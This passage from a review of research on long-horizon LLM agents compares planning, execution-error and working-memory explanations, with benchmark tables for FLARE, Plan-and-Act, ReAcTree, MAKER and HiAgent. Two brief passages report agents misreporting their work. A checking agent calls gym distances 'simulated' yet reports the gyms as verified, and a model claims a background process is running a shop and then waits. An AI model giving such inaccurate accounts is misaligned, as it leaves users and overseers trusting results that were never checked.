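To test this, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by following links in Freebase, a knowledge graph. Each question came with a piece of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so no agent could fail because a fact was missing. They kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, in the main diagnosis) and the scoring the same and changed only how the agent chose links. A greedy agent took the best-scoring link, a beam-search agent kept eight paths, and a lookahead agent followed each candidate for one more move before deciding. As questions needed more links, the greedy agent's accuracy fell fastest. Beam search slowed the decline a little, and lookahead slowed it more.

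The team also marked some of the possible first moves as traps. A trap was a link that had one of the highest local scores but put the answer out of reach or much further away, when another link still led to it.

| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

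Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy agent did, as one would expect if it accumulates more of the same misleading scores.

In the most telling test, Wang and colleagues chose the first link for the agent. All three strategies did equally well when that link was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The team concluded that early, short-sighted commitments are the main cause of failure on longer questions.

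The first result is good evidence for that within this setting, since the greedy agent did about as well as the others once it was given the first move. The second follows partly from the definition of a trap, because no strategy can reach an answer that the first link has cut off. The paths are also short, mostly one or two links in the WebQSP question set and typically two to four in the harder CWQ set. The first move is a large part of such a path, so the test doesn't show that first moves matter as much in a task of forty actions. It even gives some reason to think that greedy choices are adequate after the first move.

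### FLARE

Wang and colleagues then built FLARE, a planner that adds lookahead to an existing agent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to choose each action as follows.

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for the current state.
2. FLARE simulates a path of up to three actions. At each state, it follows the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)). Q is the average score of earlier simulated paths through that action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times FLARE has tried the action there, and c is 1.4. The second term favours actions it has seldom tried.
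3. A language model scores the whole path by comparing it with other simulated paths. If FLARE has already scored a very similar path, it reuses that score.
4. FLARE updates Q for every action along the path, so a bad ending lowers the value of the first move that led there.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest Q and starts the whole procedure again from the new state.

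The last step keeps the agent from committing to a full plan based on faulty scores. The table shows accuracy averaged across two agent frameworks and four models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o).

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

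The small Llama model with FLARE outscored GPT-4o with greedy selection in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by a tenth of a point. FLARE also chose fewer traps than simple lookahead (17.8%) and recovered from more errors (29.7%). In the 50 failed runs the team read for each strategy and question set, short-sighted first moves were the main problem for the greedy and beam-search agents. Under FLARE, more of the failures came from looping or stopping too early.

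FLARE requires more computation. With the small Llama model, it used about 21,000 tokens on average. Without the limit on candidate actions, it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. A larger token budget hardly helped the greedy agent, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain, although an agent that never compares alternatives has few ways to use them.

FLARE was also tested on 200 ALFWorld games with GPT-4o-mini. A ReAct agent solved 61.3% of the games, beam search 66.7%, tree search that committed fully to its plan 73.5%, and FLARE 77.8%.

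### Thoughts that look ahead

A ReAct agent may not be greedy in the sense of the propositions. In the lettuce example, the agent's first thought split the goal into finding, washing and placing before it touched anything. That thought stayed in the context and influenced every later choice. A model that begins the football question by writing "I need the founder first" will give "founder" the highest score, so its next choice will be both greedy and correct.

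Wang and colleagues reply that a ReAct agent doesn't test its thoughts against predicted outcomes and still chooses actions based on local signals. In their knowledge-graph experiments, however, they programmed the single-step agent to take whichever link had the highest local score. The experiments therefore show what happens when an agent chooses this way, but not that a model left to reason freely does so.

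Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld results include an agent trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good outcomes) to think before acting. It solved 77.4% of games, against 77.8% for ReAct with FLARE. They credit the trained agent with partial lookahead and describe such training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. If so, an agent can choose one action at a time and still act with foresight, provided its training has taught it which actions turn out well. The propositions apply to agents whose scores for actions ignore the future, and a ReAct agent's scores need not do so.

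Lookahead relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows what its actions will do. The proof of the third proposition uses the true transition function. An agent in a knowledge graph can read where a link leads, but in an unfamiliar kitchen it can't predict what it will see when it opens the fridge. Errors in its predictions would also compound, as errors in its actions do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover chance events, hidden information, changing surroundings or an agent that has to learn how its environment works.

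FLARE only has to rank the first actions correctly, and it replans after each one. It also did best on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld hides objects in closed containers. But its algorithm takes the transition function as an input, so someone has to supply either a copy of the environment to try actions in or a good enough model of it. Many agents that work on live websites or in real kitchens have neither.

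### Plan-and-Act: training a planner

Other systems add planning without simulating the future, by separating deciding what to do from doing it. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *PLAN-AND-ACT* that a single model struggles to keep track of a strategy while also working out which button to click. They split the job between a planner and an executor, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024.

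Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the plan and the page's code, then clicks the correct link. The planner looks at the new page and rewrites the remaining plan, which can now include the contributor's name.

Ordinary language models are rarely trained to write such plans, so the team created synthetic training data. One model invented new requests and another tried to carry them out on the websites. A third model judged the attempts, and the team kept 923 successful ones. A language model then wrote the plan that each successful run seemed to follow and matched every step to the actions that carried it out. GPT-4o used these plans to generate 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans. Finally, the team added 5,000 pairs for the kinds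 of task that the system had failed in a validation set.

The results on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, show what each component added. Each planner row from the third onwards keeps the training or features of the row above.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans from the benchmark's training set | 22.4% | 20.6% |
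| Plus plans from the successful runs | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Plus replanning after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| Plus written reasoning before each plan and action | Not tested | 57.6% |

The full system scored 57.6%, against 37.0% for the trained ReAct agent. But the trained executor solved far fewer tasks with an untrained planner than with no planner at all. The drop was even larger, from 36.4% to 17.2%, when the executor had been trained only on the benchmark's data. Erdogan and colleagues attribute these drops to plans that didn't suit the particular websites and so confused the executor. Much of what the planner gained from training may therefore have been knowledge of these sites and their typical tasks.

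A fixed plan from the best-trained planner raised the ReAct agent's score by 6.7 percentage points, or 11 more tasks out of 165. That planner was trained on about 15,000 generated plans in addition to the benchmark's own data, while the ReAct agent was trained on about 2,000 examples of acting. Doubling those examples from about 1,000 had let the ReAct agent complete only one more task. WebRL, an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning and no separate planner, scored 49.1%, above the agent with a fixed plan and below the one that replanned.

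Once the trained executor had a trained planner, replanning produced the largest single gain, at 10.3 points. Replanning is also the feature that makes the system most like ReAct. Erdogan and colleagues point out that the evolving plan also carries facts forward, such as the contributor's name, and so partly serves as a memory. Better foresight may account for part of the gain, but looking at each page a second time and keeping running notes would also help.

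### ReAcTree: a tree of subgoals

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ReAct loop but lets the agent divide its goal into subgoals as well as think and act. Each subgoal goes to a new agent, which works on it in its own context and can divide it again, so the agents form a tree that grows as the work proceeds.

When an agent divides its goal, it also chooses how to run the new agents that handle the parts. In a sequence, they work in order, and the group fails as soon as one does. In a fallback, they work in order but stop at the first success, which suits a search through several rooms. In a parallel group, they all run, one after another, even if some fail, and the group takes the majority result. Told to put wine and juice on the coffee table, ReAcTree made one subgoal for each drink, ran them as a parallel group and used fallbacks to search room after room. A ReAct agent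 given the same task never left the kitchen, so it didn't find the wine, which was in a bedroom.

The system has two memory stores as well. An episodic memory holds records of earlier runs, from which each agent retrieves examples similar to its current subgoal. The other store is a lookup table of where the agents have seen each movable object during the current task. (Choi and colleagues call this second store "working memory", but it covers only object locations.)

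The team tested ReAcTree on WAH-NL, a set of 100 household tasks that each span several rooms and have several subgoals. When both agents used the 2024 model Qwen 2.5 72B and had both types of memory, ReAcTree completed 61% of the tasks and ReAct completed 31%. To measure how much the tree itself contributed, the team removed the types of memory one at a time. Agents without episodic memory got one fixed example from a randomly chosen training task.

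| Memory | ReAct, 72B | ReAcTree, 72B | ReAct, 7B | ReAcTree, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither store | 13% | 31% | 7% | 2% |
| Location table only | 18% | 47% | 6% | 1% |
| Past examples only | 26% | 48% | 10% | 18% |
| Both stores | 31% | 61% | 13% | 37% |

With the large model and neither store, the tree raised success from 13% to 31%. Giving the ordinary ReAct agent both stores produced the same gain. The location table helped the tree more than it helped plain ReAct, adding 16 points rather than 5. With the 7B model, the tree lowered success unless the agents could retrieve suitable examples. Choi and colleagues think the small model couldn't follow a fixed example containing several levels of subgoals.

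Even the 18-point gain reflects more than planning. Besides dividing the goal, the tree gives each subgoal a short, clean context, which would help an agent with limited working memory. Its fallbacks also add a way to recover from a failed search. When the tree could use only sequences, success with both stores fell from 61% to 46%. Parallel groups made no difference to that model's score, so fallbacks account for about half of ReAcTree's 30-point lead over ReAct.

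Planning everything at the start did much worse than either approach. One method that wrote a complete plan before acting finished none of the tasks with the 72B model. Another, which sampled 50 plans, merged them into a tree of possible actions and used observations to choose among the branches, finished 9%. Neither could plan reliably when it didn't know where objects were.

On ALFRED, whose tasks are shorter and take place in one room, ReAcTree's advantage shrank to between 4.6 and 6.6 points for two Llama 3.1 models in unfamiliar rooms. This is consistent with planning mattering more in longer tasks, although the two test sets differ in other ways. Of the 39 WAH-NL tasks that the best version failed, Choi and colleagues found that only 4 involved a wrong or missing subgoal, while 13 were failed searches, 12 were errors in execution, such as confusing one object with another, and 10 had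 ambiguous instructions. ReAcTree also took longer than ReAct, averaging 75 decisions and 199 seconds on 19 tasks that both agents completed with a 70B model, compared with 60 and 109 for ReAct.

### Consistent Plan-Act: a planner and actor that confer

Splitting an agent into a planner and an actor creates a new way to fail, because the two can read the same situation differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, describe a Sokoban game in which the planner read the board correctly and set a sensible subgoal. But the actor misread one box as being a column further right than it was, pushed right twice and got the box stuck.

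To measure such disagreements, the team had both models fill in the same short form about the current screen. For Sokoban, the form covers the numbers of boxes and targets, how many boxes are already on targets, and what lies in each of the four squares around the player. A program then compared the answers. In Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and objects, the planner and actor contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs. That figure alone doesn't show that the contradictions caused the failures, because 82.9% of all runs in which the actor followed every subgoal also contained a contradiction.

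Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which the team gave actors subgoals that were impossible from the current Sokoban position. GPT-5.6-sol, a 2026 model, handed control back to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When the team added the relevant facts about the board, the model did so in 94.5%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. An actor that misreads the board will thus keep trying to carry out an impossible subgoal, and the planner can't correct a problem that isn't reported to it.

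In Consistent Plan-Act, when the two models' forms conflict, the harness pauses the game and sends both models the disputed items, without treating either form as correct. The actor rechecks the items and replies, then the planner does the same and may change the subgoal. This repeats until the forms agree or three rounds have passed, and the game then resumes with the actor's latest reply. Every exchange counts towards the limit on model calls, which is the same for the other agents.

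Having the planner, GPT-5.6-sol, confer with a weaker actor, GPT-5.6-terra, raised success in MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. But the comparison with single ReAct agents changes how that gain should be interpreted.

| Agent | Sokoban | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, terra alone | 66.2% | 31.4% |
| Sol plans, terra acts | 75.1% | 38.6% |
| Sol plans, terra acts, and they confer | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| ReAct, sol alone | 83.8% | 54.5% |
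| Sol in both roles | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| Sol in both roles, and they confer | 92.1% | 62.6% |

A stronger planner helps a weaker actor, but in MiniGrid the pair matched the stronger model working alone only when they conferred. Using sol as both planner and actor isolates the effect of splitting the roles more cleanly. Without conferring, the split made almost no difference, adding 1.2 points in Sokoban and losing 1.4 in MiniGrid. Conferring then added 7.1 points in Sokoban and 9.5 in MiniGrid. Since the models confer about the current board, much of this gain probably comes from correcting misread screens, and less from looking further ahead.

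Li and colleagues switched off the models' built-in extended reasoning for these games. If step-by-step agents fail because they don't think far enough ahead, that should have favoured a separate planner. The researchers also trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model, either as a ReAct agent or as an ordinary planner and actor, with the same number of training tokens. The ReAct version did better in all four game environments at both sizes. Training on examples in which the planner and actor resolved their disagreements reversed the result in Sokoban and MiniGrid. In MiniGrid, the larger model reached 39.7% with this training, compared with 18.5% for the ReAct version and 15.8% for the ordinary planner and actor.

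On OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, separating planning from acting mattered even less. Li and colleagues ran four 2026 models both as ReAct agents and as planner–actor pairs, and each model's two average scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Conferring added 0.7 to 0.9 points to the better of the two scores.

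## The case that agents fail in carrying out plans

An agent with a correct list of subgoals can still pick up the wrong object, mistype a command or lose count. Such errors caused more of ReAcTree's failures than bad subgoals did. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that researchers often mistake failures of execution for failures to reason. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. Their main evidence comes from a task that requires no planning.

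### The running-sum test

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one of the words and must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The words serve as the plan, since each one determines the next step, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs. The model therefore can't choose a bad order or look in the wrong place.

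Sinha and colleagues ran 100 of these sequences on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% step accuracy would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went longer before making a mistake, although every model was given the same dictionary.

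The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date while doing something else. Their explanation is similar to the one based on working memory, although the latest total was always available in the model's own last reply.

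### Self-conditioning

The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total is wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward can't explain the decline. The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the model's errors accumulating in it.

To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the format of the model's own replies. They set the share of past answers that were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy falls further when a history of the same length contains more errors, the errors must be the cause.

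Both causes had an effect. Larger models coped better with length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors. But even their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text will continue, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in question answering, where performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five.

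An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, keep a ledger in which each line began with the number of records so far. Without interference, the model got this count right on all 8,000 lines across 20 runs. Serval then raised one past count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each new line correctly added one to the line before, so every one of those turns would be correct by the standard of the running-sum test, even though every count was wrong. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

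Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (research questions) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, but ALFWorld's unhelpful replies to failed commands can also cause this repetition.

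### Hiding errors and correcting them

If a model's past errors cause new ones, removing those errors from its context should help. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns let it continue for longer. Asking it to recheck its previous answers worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

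A running sum needs only the latest total, so the model loses little when earlier turns disappear. Most agents also change something outside their context, and deleting the record of a mistake doesn't undo the mistake. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They saved 319 half-finished grids in which an agent had already entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

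The new agent's score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that it got right. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the team edited the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The score was then 44%, compared with 50% for an unedited history. The note and the edit differed in more than truthfulness, because the note also came as a message from the user. Still, removing the error from the history lowered the score when the error remained in the grid, so designers can't fix self-conditioning just by editing the history.

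The running-sum test also gives no credit for recovery, because a run fails at its first mistake. Agents with a screen or a web page in front of them often do recover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. The rate was 55% for agents operating desktop and browser software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, and 33% for a web agent using GPT-5. (The records of the web agent contained no screenshots, so some of its recoveries may have been harder to confirm.)

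### What thinking changes

Thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in the running-sum test. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning. A ReAct agent built on a non-thinking model is probably just as susceptible, because it also keeps its old thoughts in its context.

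Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single message and asked only for the final total. Unlike in the turn-by-turn test, the model never sees its own earlier replies. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 432 words for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

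Similar tests on some later models show that thinking hasn't removed the problem. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models a complete list of arithmetic steps and two starting numbers, and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The average includes some very weak models, but Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each lost more than 55 percentage points. In many of the failures, the model gave no answer or abandoned the list partway.

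In this test, however, the steps can also get harder as the list gets longer. Multiplying at every step can turn two-digit inputs into a number with more than 90 digits, so the later steps are far harder than the early ones. The running sum has this problem to a much lesser degree. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) avoids arithmetic by having models follow a finite-state machine, a set of rules that gives the next state for each state and input. The models followed short sequences accurately but failed on long ones, and larger models were still unstable over long runs.

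### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how far a model can get if the harness catches its mistakes. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments they cite, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

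Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model without built-in thinking, for each vote on each move. Each call contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since rambling replies are wrong far more often. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

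Suppose that each reply is correct with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. The correct answer then becomes the first to lead by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini made errors in around one in a thousand replies of normal length. If every error were independent, a system with that error rate and no voting would have practically no chance of finishing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise its chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer puzzle needs few additional votes.

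Majority voting helped very little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum with a Gemma 3 model. A likely reason is that all the votes on a turn came from the same long history, with the same errors in it. In contrast, each of MAKER's calls starts from a short description of the current position, and the model's errors were close to independent. In two passes over the same 10,000 sample moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice.

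MAKER is an extreme case of an enforced plan, and people supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution, not the ability to find a strategy. They assume that someone has already divided the task into steps, and that at each step the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. The Hanoi strategy meets both conditions because it fixes a single correct move for every position. But in the question about FC Barcelona's founder, if a model usually picks the link "country" over "founder", asking it more often only makes the wrong choice more certain. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let models propose and vote on the division into steps, with promising first results on multiplying large numbers.

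The result supports the execution explanation for tasks with a known procedure, since a small model could follow one for a million steps once the harness filtered out its errors. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the voting alone, because short, fresh contexts also prevent self-conditioning and remove the need for the model to remember anything.

### Where errors enter failed runs

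Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the source of failure in 95 failed runs on more varied tasks, mainly questions that required web research. (This group is distinct from the Wang-led groups behind HORIZON and FLARE.) The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles pass work to each other. Claude, a language model, read every run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

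Half of these faults occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one of these runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption.

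These figures come only from failed runs. They leave out every run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Many of the runs were also short: the median length for the 59 runs from one system was nine steps, and 18% of nine steps is less than two. When an agent gets stuck after a mistake, the run grows longer, which makes the mistake appear to come earlier in it.

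No human checked a sample of Claude's annotations to measure agreement. The closest comparison is with existing human labels, which mark the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice was within one step of the label in 52 of those. Some of the faults also can't occur in a single ReAct agent. In 10 runs, for example, a managing agent failed to hand the task over to its team correctly, usually because it garbled or misstated the task.

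The same runs give the planning explanation some support. Claude judged that 56 of them failed because of a fault in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so an agent restored to the moment before its mistake would have repeated it. It judged that a restore would have been enough in 35 runs, as one would expect if the agent had merely slipped. Fewer than 56 runs had a faulty plan, because that count includes garbled task descriptions and bad stopping rules, and nobody reran the agents to test the judgements. Still, these counts fit poorly with the view that agents mostly know what to do but fail to do it.

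### When the agent has choices

The running-sum task shows that execution errors alone can make an agent fail. It can't show how often they cause failure in other tasks, because Sinha and colleagues designed it to exclude other causes, including the short-sighted choices that ruin a game of Sokoban. Similarly, *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that a falling success curve is evidence of how an agent will perform in use but doesn't identify what causes the decline.

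The results for thinking models make it harder to blame simple slips for most failures. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step of the single-message test, it got about 99.99% of steps right. An agent that accurate would finish more than 99% of forty-action tasks, yet newer thinking models still fail many tasks of about that size, such as the hospital paperwork in HEALTHADMINBENCH. Either real actions are much harder to carry out than looking up a number and adding it, or something other than execution is causing the failures.

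Some long tasks also go well. *StoreBench* (2026) had seven models run a simulated online shop for 365 days, with twelve operations a day, and six scored higher than they had on short tasks in the same shop. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.971 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.976, near the top of the scale. The year-long runs used a different harness with extended thinking, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A low score on a long run need not come from accumulated mistakes. In four of its nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the one model that did worse, stated that a background process was running the shop and waited. It averaged about 0.1 in those attempts and 0.799 in the other five.

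Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, tested planning and execution together in three small text games where the agent has choices. The agent removes items from a list until it matches a target, searches a branching tree for a value, or walks across a grid with holes in it. A program can work out the best next move at any point, so the team could give a ReAct agent a perfect hint at every step, describing a small subtask that needed no thought about later moves. The team could also tell the agent the exact current state and then remove the older history.

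With Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and thinking switched off, more than 60% of moves could be optimal in games so long that the agent almost never won. That fits the execution explanation. But hints about the next step raised success in most settings, and they clearly helped in the grid, so the agents had also been choosing badly. (A hint at every step does more than a plan would, because it also tells the agent how far it has got.)

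In the list game, perfect hints made little difference. Each removal shifts the positions of all later items, and one wrong removal loses the game. The agents improved most in this game when the team replaced the history with a short statement of the current list. In the tree search, they improved most when given an exact account of the current state.

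## The case that working memory is the limit

The agents in LUMINA's list game had a full record of their moves but couldn't reliably work out the current state of the game from it. According to the working-memory explanation, ReAct agents fail on tasks with many subtasks for the same reason. Each subtask makes the record longer, and the facts the agent needs either drop out of it or become harder to use.

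If each cycle of thought, action and observation adds 500 tokens, the context holds 20,000 tokens after 40 steps. The model rereads the whole record before every action, so by step 40 it has processed about 400,000 tokens. Much of the context is out of date. The observation that a lettuce is on the dining table stays there after the agent has carried the lettuce to the sink. Failed commands also stay in the context, where they can lead to more errors through self-conditioning. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites earlier findings that models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the model retrieves the right facts.

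### Three ways to lose a fork

In the three-object kitchen task, the agent observes the fork in the sink while washing the lettuce. By the time it needs the fork, it may have lost that fact in any of three ways.

The harness may have cut the turn that gave the fork's location, since a harness with a fixed token limit can drop the oldest turns to make room for new ones. The agent then has to search the kitchen again. Saving such facts outside the context, as ReAcTree does with its table of object locations, fixes this. So does a larger context window, which lets the model take in more text at once.

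A summary may also have dropped the fact. If the harness replaces the first ten turns with "washed the lettuce and put it on the table", the summary is accurate but leaves out the fork, which had nothing to do with the lettuce. The remedy is to write summaries with the remaining subtasks in mind and keep the original record where the agent can reopen it. Summarising can also fail outright. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a command-line terminal, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the context budget. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents then repeated work they had already finished, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

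Finally, the fact may still be in the context without affecting the agent's choice. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in the household simulator ALFRED that had already put one pillow in place. It then took the pillow it could see as its next target, and kept picking it up and putting it down. The team found that failed agents in all kinds of environments often misread their history this way, mistaking finished work for the current goal. A larger context window can't help, because the history is already in the context. The agent needs a short, current statement of what it has done and what remains, preferably in place of the old record.

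### HiAgent: subgoals as units of memory

In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 system that uses subgoals to determine what stays in the context.

1. Before acting, the model writes a subgoal, such as taking the flat tyre off a car.
2. It acts towards that subgoal, and every action and observation stays in the context.
3. When the model judges that it has reached the subgoal, another model call summarises the work and notes whether it succeeded. The harness puts the summary in place of the detailed record.
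4. The model writes the next subgoal and continues.
5. If the model needs an old detail, for example to find out why an earlier subgoal failed, it can call up the full record of that subgoal.

While the agent works on subgoal n, its context is therefore

(g₀, s₀, …, gₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …)

where each g is a subgoal, each s is a summary, and the actions a and observations o belong only to the current subgoal. In the 40-step example, ten subgoals of four steps each would leave about 2,500 tokens in the context at the end instead of 20,000, if each finished subgoal and its summary took 50 tokens.

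The team tested HiAgent with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, on five kinds of task with a limit of 30 steps. The standard agent kept its whole history.

| Task | Success, standard | Success, HiAgent | Steps, standard | Steps, HiAgent | HiAgent's context, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30% | 60% | 25.0 | 18.6 | 67% |
| Gripper (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% | 25.2 | 24.8 | 50% |
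| Tyreworld (changing a tyre) | 10% | 60% | 28.4 | 19.0 | 74% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 10% | 30% | 26.9 | 24.5 | 67% |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 5% | 10% | 26.6 | 26.2 | 67% |
| Average | 21% | 42% | 26.4 | 22.6 | 65% |

The success rate doubled, and the average run was 3.8 steps shorter. The step averages seem to include failed runs, which can last the full 30 steps, so part of the reduction comes from the higher success rate.

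### Subgoals or a shorter context?

HiAgent makes the agent state subgoals and also hides finished work. Hu and colleagues separated these two changes in tests on Tyreworld.

| Version | Success | Goal conditions met | Context, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 39% | 100% |
| Subgoals, with the full record kept | 40% | 67% | 113% |
| HiAgent | 60% | 76% | 74% |
| HiAgent without access to old records | 50% | 77% | 77% |
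| HiAgent with the last observation in place of each summary | 30% | 68% | 82% |
| HiAgent with neither summaries nor access to old records | 30% | 62% | 79% |

Stating subgoals accounted for 30 of the 50 points gained, even though it lengthened the context. Hiding finished work added the other 20, but only with proper summaries. When the harness kept just the last observation from each subgoal, the agent did worse than when it kept everything. A shorter context was therefore not enough by itself. The Gripper result is further evidence of this, since HiAgent halved the context there and success didn't change.

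These comparisons use very little data. Every success rate for Tyreworld is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten puzzles, so the 20-point gain from hiding finished work may be just two more puzzles solved. Hu and colleagues found statistically significant improvements in progress and number of steps, but for the whole system across all the tasks, not for its parts.

The standard agent also produced actions without written thoughts, so it wasn't a full ReAct agent. A ReAct agent often states its subgoals in its thoughts, as the one fetching the lettuce did, so it might gain less from the subgoals than this agent did.

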